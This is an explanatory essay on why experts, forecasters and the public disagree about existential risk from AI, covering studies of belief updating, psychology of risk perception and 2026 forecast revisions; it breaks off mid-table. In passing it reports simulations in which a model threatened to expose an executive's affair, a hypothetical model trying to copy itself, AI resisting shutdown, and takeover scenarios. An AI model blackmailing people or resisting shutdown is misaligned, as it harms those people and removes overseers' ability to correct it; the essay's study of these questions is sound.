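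A person who expects the danger in 2300 can accept every warning about it and still think there is plenty of time before AI development needs to stop. But several sceptics thought their low estimates of the risk already justified action. One described the risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Campaigners who want support for precautions may not need to persuade such people that the risk is as high as 25%.

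### Arguments with many steps

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to reason, and not only about AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humans, who had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, given how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

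They also trusted long chains of reasoning to different degrees. A concerned participant under the alias Teshi pointed out that both groups multiplied probabilities but started from opposite ends. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a sceptic thinks that four things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and gives each a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then

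0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%

Now suppose a concerned person thinks that four things must go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 90% chance in the same way. The chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% risk. This second person sounds optimistic about every step, yet their risk estimate is about 200 times as high as the first person's. Arguing about the individual steps won't resolve this, because the two people disagree about what happens by default.

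The sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they gave much weight to a theory that predicted it. The concerned group replied that past experience is a poor guide to something unprecedented. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why people differ in this way, but suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute. This explanation is plausible, but it has weaker support than the forecasts do because it rests mainly on reading the participants' comments.

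### How far the result generalises

With 11 people in a group, the median is a single person's answer. Many of the questions can't be ranked reliably, and participants within each group disagreed about which way an event should change their views. The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the same people's views would have changed in those eight weeks without talking to each other.

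The researchers looked for participants at the extremes, which made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already kept their low estimates through a whole tournament about existential risk, and many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety. We can learn a lot from the result about people like these, but very little about an undecided voter or a minister who has never heard the case.

The focus on extinction and near-total collapse may also have exaggerated the gap. Many people who fear AI think humans are more likely to lose control of the future than to die out. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the medians were 32% and 1%, which are proportionally closer than 25% and 0.1% but still far apart.

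Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration.

### Other attempts to settle old disagreements

The outcome would probably not have surprised Nate Soares, who wrote the essay about trying for years to reach agreement with Christiano. One explanation in the essay, which fits the forecasting project well, is that established thinkers in the field already agree about most things that can be tested easily, so their remaining disagreements are hard to settle. Soares still recommends writing arguments down, because an argument aimed at one stubborn opponent may convince a bystander. The project can't test that idea because it measured only the people who were arguing.

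Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have a somewhat better record of changing minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and about 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

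Those figures probably overstate how well the collaborations went. The researchers contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The scholars were also judging themselves, and none said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, while five complained that their opponents had not shifted their views enough. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the survey, also worked on the AI project and has long promoted the method.

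Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would consider doing it again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. Unlike the AI forecasters, they could design an experiment together, agree in advance on what each result would mean, and then run it. No experiment can test what will happen in 2100, but sceptics and concerned researchers could do this for smaller questions, such as whether current AI systems resist being switched off when staying on would help them finish a task.

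## Why people hold firm views about dangers nobody has yet seen

A weather forecaster finds out within a day whether it rained, and after giving a 70% chance of rain a few hundred times, can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. People who forecast an AI catastrophe can't check their estimates this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, points out that these estimates rely on theory and expert judgment about events that have never happened, and that there is no standard method for making them.

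Years without a catastrophe do little to settle the disagreement either. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, with the same risk every year, and another puts it at 0.1%. The first person gives next year about a 99.6% chance of passing safely, and the second gives it nearly 100%. If the year does pass safely, it will be what both expected, so neither will have much reason to change their mind.

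*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, whereas uncertainty about a fair die comes mostly from chance. Lohn's example is a die with only three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, but as many as four could. Someone who has to give a single probability might say one in three, the share of stars among the visible faces.

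A single number for AI risk can hide the same problem. Lohn suggests dividing a person's confidence into three parts: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Two people might both say 25%:

- 25% for, 75% against, no ignorance
- 0.1% for, 0.3% against, 99.6% ignorance

In both cases, a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe. But the second person has so little evidence that learning something new could reasonably change their estimate a lot.

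Experts can't settle the question because they disagree too, and people can find a well-qualified expert to support almost any view. With so little evidence to resolve the disagreement, people's views depend more on what they already believed, whom they trust and how the technology makes them feel.

### Liking the evidence that agrees with you

People tend to think more highly of evidence when it supports what they already believe, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1979 with 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. All the students read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting it doesn't. They rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other,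 while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

After reading both studies, the students also said their views had moved further apart. If evidence generally had this effect, warning an AI executive about the danger could make them more dismissive. Researchers call this effect backfire or backlash.

But the 1979 experiment was a poor test of backlash. All the students read the same mixed evidence, so nobody could compare them with people who had read something else. The researchers also relied on the students' own accounts of how their views had changed.

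Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed both problems. They gave nearly 700 Americans randomly chosen pairs of studies about the death penalty, then asked for their current views. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, people who read two studies that found deterrence ended up about one point higher than people who read two that found the opposite. The difference was about the same among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Participants still preferred the studies they agreed with, and among those who read one of each, supporters and opponents still said their views had moved further apart. People therefore seem to be poor judges of how evidence has affected them.

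Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on the minimum wage and gun control. The gun control experiment involved 2,122 people and took place shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. The effects are averages, so a few individuals may have moved the other way.

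Other researchers have also found little backlash. According to Guess and Coppock, the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tried 36 versions of an earlier experiment that had seemed to show backlash, and found it in only one. But in a 2016 interview with Poynter, Wood and Porter said that people were especially happy to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side. Kuhn and Lao had already found, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), that mixed evidence sometimes pushes people from moderate to more extreme views, but not often.

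In a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues that opposed groups usually move in the same direction by about the same amount. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat tax. Republicans and Democrats both moved towards his position by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. The same thing happened among policy professionals in Washington, where Republicans and Democrats started about two and a half points apart. These professionals are more like the people AI campaigners need to persuade than most research participants are.

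The effects are small, however. Coppock estimates that a typical one is about five percentage points, and that between a third and a half of it remains after ten days. If everyone moves by the same amount, they get no closer to agreement. A sceptic whose estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 10% is still 35 points from a worried person whose estimate rises from 40% to 45%.

In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, other political scientists questioned how far the findings from Coppock's experiments apply to real politics. John Sides pointed out that most political messages reveal which side they come from, which the experiments mostly leave out. Jamie Druckman and Andrew Little noted that a lack of backlash doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. It could make unwelcome evidence less effective, which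 may be why people with opposing views don't converge.

### How the same news can divide reasonable people

People can also respond to the same evidence in opposite ways without being biased. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. An AI company then announces that its newest model tried to copy itself during a test.

Ana trusts the company, and thinks this announcement is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Ben thinks companies exaggerate how powerful their products are, especially when the products are disappointing, so he thinks the announcement is only half as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, Ana's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9 and Ben's go from 1:9 to 1:18. Ana now thinks the risk is 25%, and Ben thinks it is about 5%.

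Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They disagree about the company, and arguing about what the model did in the test won't resolve that.

Distrust can also explain biased assimilation. Coppock imagines people who doubt climate change and think that only 5% of published studies are good. They believe that a good study would almost never find that climate change is real, while a bad one usually would. They should therefore give a study that finds climate change is real about a 0.05% chance of being good, and a study that finds the opposite a 51% chance. They are badly wrong about the climate, but given those beliefs, it makes sense for them to rate the two studies so differently.

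So we can't tell from a split alone whether either side is being unreasonable. People may distrust a source because they dislike what it reports. Coppock points out that almost any change of belief fits Bayes's rule if we can choose what the person believed about the evidence. A better test is whether someone applies the same standards to evidence for both sides. If Ben dismisses the company's warnings because it wants attention, he should be equally suspicious when it says its models are safe.

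### Dread and unfamiliarity

People often judge a danger by how it makes them feel. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how different groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths each year, but the other groups also considered the kind of danger.

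Slovic found that two groups of characteristics shaped how people judged risks. One was dread, which is greatest for dangers that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which is greatest for new dangers that people can't see and scientists don't yet understand. Dread mattered more, and people wanted stricter regulation of the technologies they dreaded.

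Superintelligence ought to score very high on both dread and unfamiliarity, since the worst outcome would kill everyone and nobody has seen it. But a chatbot that helps with homework is neither dreadful nor unfamiliar. Two people asked about "the risks of AI" may react quite differently because they are picturing different things.

Good feelings can distort people's judgment too. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave people information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were large tended to rate the risks as lower, though they had read nothing about them. Someone who enjoys using AI or expects it to cure diseases might underestimate its dangers in the same way, while someone who resents it for threatening their job might overestimate them.

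Slovic's two characteristics help explain why people on average fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but they are less good at explaining why some people fear nuclear power more than others do. Dread can be justified. A danger that could kill everyone at once is different from one that kills the same number of people over many centuries, because nobody would be left to recover. Researchers could compare people's fears of nuclear power with the number of deaths from it. There is no such number for existential risk from AI, so it is hard to say whether people's feelings about it are too strong or too weak.

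### Values and an unfamiliar technology

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of their group, a theory he calls cultural cognition. Somebody who admires business and dislikes regulation has a reason to doubt that industry causes serious harm, because admitting the harm would strengthen the case for regulation. Somebody who distrusts business and wants more equality has a reason to believe that it does.

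Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2009 with nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, which few Americans knew much about. They surveyed more than 1,800 people and gave some of them a short, balanced text on its possible benefits and risks. The text divided its readers by their values. Those with individualist and hierarchical values saw more benefit, while those with egalitarian and communitarian values saw more risk. Opinions differed little by values among people who hadn't read it.

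This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes public education will produce agreement about AI. But the text contained arguments for both sides, so people may have given more weight to the half they found more plausible. The result doesn't show that clear evidence of danger would make anyone less worried. Guess and Coppock also looked for groups whose views moved against the evidence, including groups with different political ideologies, and found none.

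Attempts to replicate related work by Kahan have had mixed results. Kahan and colleagues had reported that people who are good with numbers are especially likely to misread data in ways that suit their politics. In a large replication published in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues found that people's politics did affect how they read the data, but found no good evidence that skill with numbers generally made this worse.

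Kahan's theory doesn't clearly predict which side people will take on AI. A conservative might see AI companies as successful businesses under attack from regulators, or as a threat to families and religion. A progressive might see AI as a danger created by billionaires, or see talk of extinction as a distraction from the harm they are already doing. If each party's politicians settle on one of these views, people may start to base their estimates of the risk on their party too.

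### Right and wrong

Some people see their position on AI as a matter of right and wrong, which the psychologist Linda Skitka calls a moral conviction. Such views are unusually resistant to social pressure. In a 2012 study by Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka, people faced a majority that seemed to disagree with them about whether torture is acceptable. The more they saw the question as a moral one, the less they gave in to the majority.

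Researchers can't easily assign moral convictions at random, so people with strong ones may differ in other ways that make them stubborn. Resisting a majority is also different from resisting evidence, and is sometimes admirable.

Both sides of the AI debate have moral reasons to stand firm. A campaigner may think it is wrong for a company to risk everybody's lives, while a developer may think it is wrong to delay a technology that could save millions of people from disease. Each can then see compromise as a betrayal, even if they agree on the probabilities.

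People with strong views are not generally closed-minded. In an adversarial collaboration between researchers with rival theories of political rigidity, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested how 6,181 Americans changed their political beliefs in response to evidence. Participants' politics barely predicted how much they changed their minds. People with extreme politics changed their beliefs slightly less than moderates, and conservatives slightly less than liberals. The gap between conservatives and liberals was about 0.05 standard deviations, so the average conservative was more rigid than about 52% of liberals.

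### Following other people

Most people can't check the technical arguments about AI themselves, so they rely on people they trust. This is often sensible, but they may not notice how much they do it.

In *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) showed liberal and conservative students either a generous or a strict welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Those who were told judged the policy almost entirely by their party's position and hardly at all by its content. They denied that their party's position had influenced them, but expected party positions to influence other people, particularly their opponents. Later experiments, which Druckman mentions in the discussion of Coppock's book, suggest that content still matters when people know their party's position.

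A new engineer at a company where everyone laughs at talk of extinction may soon find the idea silly, and a student who joins an AI safety group may come to think that catastrophe is likely, in both cases largely because the people around them think so. Those people may be better informed, but the newcomer can easily overestimate how much evidence their agreement provides.

Suppose five colleagues all say that AI is dangerous. If each of them worked it out independently, and each opinion is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, the five opinions together multiply the odds that the danger is real by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If four of them are repeating what the fifth said, the five opinions multiply the odds by only 2. The same calculation applies to five colleagues who all say that AI is safe.

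### Pay and careers

People also have an interest in believing that their work is worthwhile. An AI engineer with valuable shares in their company would have to give up a lot if they decided its work should stop. Someone who works for an AI safety organisation could lose their job and much of their professional standing if everyone concluded the danger was imaginary.

An experiment reported in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows how a personal stake can affect the way people read evidence. Pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit for real money. When they learned which side they were on before reading the case, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Everyone had the same documents, but people who already had a side seem to have read them in its favour, even though they had held that interest for less than a day. Some people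 in AI have held their interests for much longer and built whole careers on them.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence on whether this happens in AI. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, on how much they agreed with common claims about AI. These are the average answers, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

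| Claim | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were not much more dismissive of the danger than academics, and they were slightly less likely to say that safety work wastes time. This suggests that company pay is not the main reason why experts dismiss the danger. Safety researchers stood out far more, as they were more worried than other experts. Their jobs may have caused this, but it is at least as likely that they chose those jobs because they were already worried.

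These comparisons are rough. About 10% of the people Field contacted answered, and the sample included only around ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Many academics also hope to work in industry or receive money from it, so they may share some of its interests.

If someone has a stake in a conclusion, that is a good reason to check their argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Both sides in the AI debate could dismiss each other indefinitely by pointing to such stakes.

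### What AI experts disagree about

Field found that the experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and thought future systems would have no goals of their own. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, 77% of all the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Experts who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. Among experts who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving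 AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Only fairly weak evidence supports Field's suggestion that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the differences in people's answers. People who are worried about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety in the first place.

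Field tested more directly whether reading changes experts' views. Each expert read one of four short texts, such as an excerpt about the danger by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or an ordinary magazine article about AI. None had a clear effect. This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument. But the survey had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small effect, and nobody can learn a whole subject from an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read.

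*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses several language models to analyse the arguments guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. The revised version from September 2026 covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and includes 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk.

The models broke each argument down into premises, including some the speaker had left unstated. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where they conflicted. If two conflicts were connected, the models identified which one caused the other. Koçak and colleagues call these underlying conflicts "roots".

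| Type of premise | Share of roots | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Most of the rest were about definitions. So the guests mainly disagreed about how AI would develop and what it would cause, and much less about what would be good or bad.

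Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about the danger of AI, though both think human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop defences along the way, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages like a spam filter. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, argued in a separate interview that people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. The two could agree completely about the value of human life and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence.

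The results fit Field's survey and the eight-week exchange between experts and forecasters, which also found disagreement about forecasts and how the world works. Two human reviewers checked 200 arguments from the podcast and had no objections to 196 of them. But the guests on one technology podcast are not typical of everyone who argues about AI, and fewer than 200 conclusions produced the thousands of pairs formed by comparing every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one.

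The bigger limitation is that people's stated reasons may not be what convinced them. Suppose an executive says that AI will improve slowly enough for engineers to fix problems as they arise. Koçak and colleagues would classify a dispute over this claim as a disagreement about forecasts, even if the executive believes it mainly because stopping would ruin the company. They make no claim about why people hold their views, so their findings are compatible with what psychologists have learned about dread, values and self-interest.

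The public argument about AI is mostly about forecasts and causes, so people can test some of the claims, for example by checking whether safety methods keep up as AI systems become more capable. Koçak and colleagues worry that this could change if the dispute becomes political. Once people see a view about AI as part of who they are, a failed forecast may not be enough to make them give it up.

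## Which messages, speakers and events have changed views of AI risk

People's views of AI risk can change because of a message, the person who delivers it, or an event. The three often occur together. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 and warned of AI's dangers, newspaper readers encountered all three at once. Experiments can, at least in principle, separate the effect of a message from the effect of the person delivering it. Events are harder to study because they reach everybody at about the same time and leave no comparison group.

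### One sitting with alarming articles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how a single reading session changes what people think. Americans with no background in computer science each read three articles about AI and answered questions before and after. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test, which left 815 people.

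The researchers mainly wanted to know whether wording matters, because critics complain that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. They wrote two versions of the same neutral articles. In one, they wrote that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other they replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them". The evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

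A separate group of 97 people read a packet that the researchers called "Doomsday" and included to check that reading could change anyone's views at all. It contained excerpts from an academic overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. One passage compared AI to nuclear weapons.

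The researchers reported Bayes factors, which here are likelihood ratios for a change in people's views against no change.

| Belief | Bayes factor | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 147,324 for a change | More negative |
| How well testing can make AI safe | 37 for a change | Less confident |
| Whether humans will lose control of AI | Inconclusive | Unclear |
| Whether AI will replace human work | 7 against a change | None found |
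| How responsible developers are for harm | 3 against a change | None found |

A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change rather than its size, but a rough conversion for a group of 97 suggests that the first shift was about half a standard deviation of the individual changes and the second about a third. Both are sizeable given that the work took well under an hour on average.

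But the experiment doesn't show whether readers' beliefs about losing control of AI changed, and those are the beliefs closest to existential risk. Hinton also warned that AI might flood the internet with false information, and a reader could come to think worse of AI for that reason without expecting it to escape human control.

The result on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the second set tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. But the researchers didn't compare the Doomsday readers with people who had read something else. People who have read three frightening articles can also guess which answer the researchers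 expect.

Nobody questioned the readers again. If the effect fades as quickly as the effects in Coppock's experiments on other political subjects, between a third and a half of it would remain after ten days.

### Extinction and everyday harms

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, tested newspaper articles and videos about AI on American and Dutch audiences. It asked people to name likely causes of human extinction before and after they saw the material, and more of them named AI afterwards. This shows that people took in the message, but it is weaker evidence that they believed it, since people who have just read about AI will think of it more easily.

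In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harm that AI already does, such as discrimination by biased systems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports the experiments, which compared these headlines with others about AI's present harms or its benefits. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. The results count against some critics' worry that stories about extinction distract the public from present harms.

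This is good evidence that a person can hold both worries at once, but it doesn't rule out one worry distracting institutions from the other. A parliamentary committee with time for one hearing on AI has to choose a subject, and so does a newspaper with room for one front-page story.

The finding that people cared more about present harms may be the more important one for campaigners, because a headline can raise concern about extinction and still leave it a low priority.

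### The same claim from different people

The cleanest test of a messenger's influence would attribute the same warning to different speakers, such as a scientist, a company head, a senator and a neighbour. The Doomsday packet can't isolate any one messenger's effect because it mixed academics, a famous scientist and an AI company.

Experiments on other subjects have had mixed results on how much the source of a message matters. Students in Cohen's study judged a welfare policy almost entirely by which party backed it, but people who believed conspiracy theories responded equally well to facts from a supposed expert and from an AI. People can use a party label to see which side a policy is on, while facts about a conspiracy theory can persuade regardless of who presents them. Most warnings about superintelligence fall between these cases because they give reasons that few listeners can check.

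The closest thing to a test of whether the messenger matters on AI happened by accident in November 2026. Companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research when METR, the testing organisation, published its own assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

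Many people changed their forecasts. In a second post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked why these people had needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, and said they should have made much of the change months earlier.

A company gains from sounding as if it is ahead, which may make its announcement of a speed-up weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would announce a large speed-up 90% of the time if it were real and 45% of the time if it weren't. The announcement would then double the odds that the speed-up is real. If an outside evaluator would confirm a real speed-up 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, its confirmation would multiply the odds by eight. Someone who started at 20% would go to 33% after hearing from the company, or to 67% after hearing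 from the evaluator.

The comparison is imperfect because METR also added estimates and analysis. METR's independence was limited, since the assessment depended on access that Anthropic granted, and Anthropic redacted parts of it.

People may also have discounted AI companies' forecasts too heavily. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

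Readers had accused Todd of falling for AI executives' hype in one of his own articles, from March 2025. He now thinks the article was too cautious. But these forecasts were about how fast AI would advance, and an executive who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do next year may still be wrong about whether anybody can control it.

### Three scientists with the same prize

In 2023, Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds about the dangers of AI. They had shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI.

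Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or longer to become smarter than people, and no longer thought so. He changed his mind partly because of how well recent chatbots performed, and partly because of a theoretical argument that thousands of copies of one AI model can each learn something different and then share it all at once, which human brains can't do. He also regretted some of his work, but consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

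Bengio gave a similar account. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, and now thought it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. He already knew the arguments about losing control of AI, and later wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work might be harmful. This suggests that ChatGPT, besides being evidence about the technology, made a familiar argument harder to put aside.

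LeCun saw the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio and did not become alarmed. He thought language models were a dead end that other methods would soon replace, so a better one was not much of a step towards superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio thought it was a significant step. The three had similar training and the same evidence but interpreted it differently.

The two who changed their minds are also much better known for it than LeCun is for keeping his view. A scientist whose view stays the same after seeing ChatGPT has nothing new to announce. Counting public conversions therefore overstates how often evidence changes people's minds.

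### A year of revised forecasts

Forecasters who regularly publish their estimates leave a better record of how their views change. The AI Futures Project is a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its members have since moved their predicted dates both earlier and later.

The AI Futures Project first moved its forecast later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that full automation of coding would arrive about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the meantime. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario had forecast, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

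The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier since then.

Less than three months later, the group moved its forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35–65%.

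They name METR's report as the biggest single reason. METR had guessed that about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace was due to AI. On a multiplying scale, 80% of a doubling is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

which is close to the group's own figure of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. It was also about five months ahead of the original scenario.

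In 2025 forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them much earlier, both times based on how much AI speeds up AI research. They seem to have been responding to evidence rather than just growing more alarmed. They could also see how wrong they had been, because they had written down a probability beforehand.

The new dates are still uncertain. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its methods gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028, and most of those methods start from METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed that the dates should be earlier, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

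Mowshowitz said many other people were reconsidering their predicted dates. In the same month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

New evidence can also make people expect slower progress. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave reasons to expect fairly steady progress over the next year or two. Its author had expected somewhat more improvement in software engineering that year and saw no particular reason to expect a faster pace.

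### When AI arrives and how dangerous it is

Most of these revisions are about when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be, though the two beliefs are connected.

Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives, and is 90% likely to arrive by 2100. They therefore put the risk of catastrophe this century at 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%. They then read METR's report and raise their chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 20% to 60%. Their estimate of the risk by 2030 triples, from 6% to 18%, but their estimate for the century stays at 27%, because they haven't changed their view of how dangerous superintelligence is or how likely it is to arrive by 2100.

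An earlier date can also increase the total risk if people need time to prepare, as Lifland and colleagues argue. They think companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the intended aims, and they want the industry to pause or substantially slow down. Paul Christiano was once among the more optimistic AI safety researchers. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and also called for a pause until researchers know much better how to keep AI under control.

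Many experts were still far less worried. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* gave experts' estimates of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It listed these alongside Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. The experts' estimates predate METR's report, and a single set of estimates can't show a trend. But AI had already been beating most forecasts for well over a year, so fast progress had not been enough to bring the experts' estimates close to Amodei's.

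### The same progress, different forecasts

People can agree about what AI will do next and still disagree about what will happen after that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be chance.

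Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize. They disagree about how much benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, reveal. Erdil has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away, but need not expect slower benchmark gains than Lifland does. Lifland takes a high score as a sign of human-level AI, while Erdil takes it mostly as a sign that AI has become good at benchmarks, so more high scores won't settle their disagreement.

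The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows something similar among larger groups surveyed that spring. The questions were about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In late April, the best systems could complete tasks that take an expert 1.5 hours.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours |
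|---|---|---|
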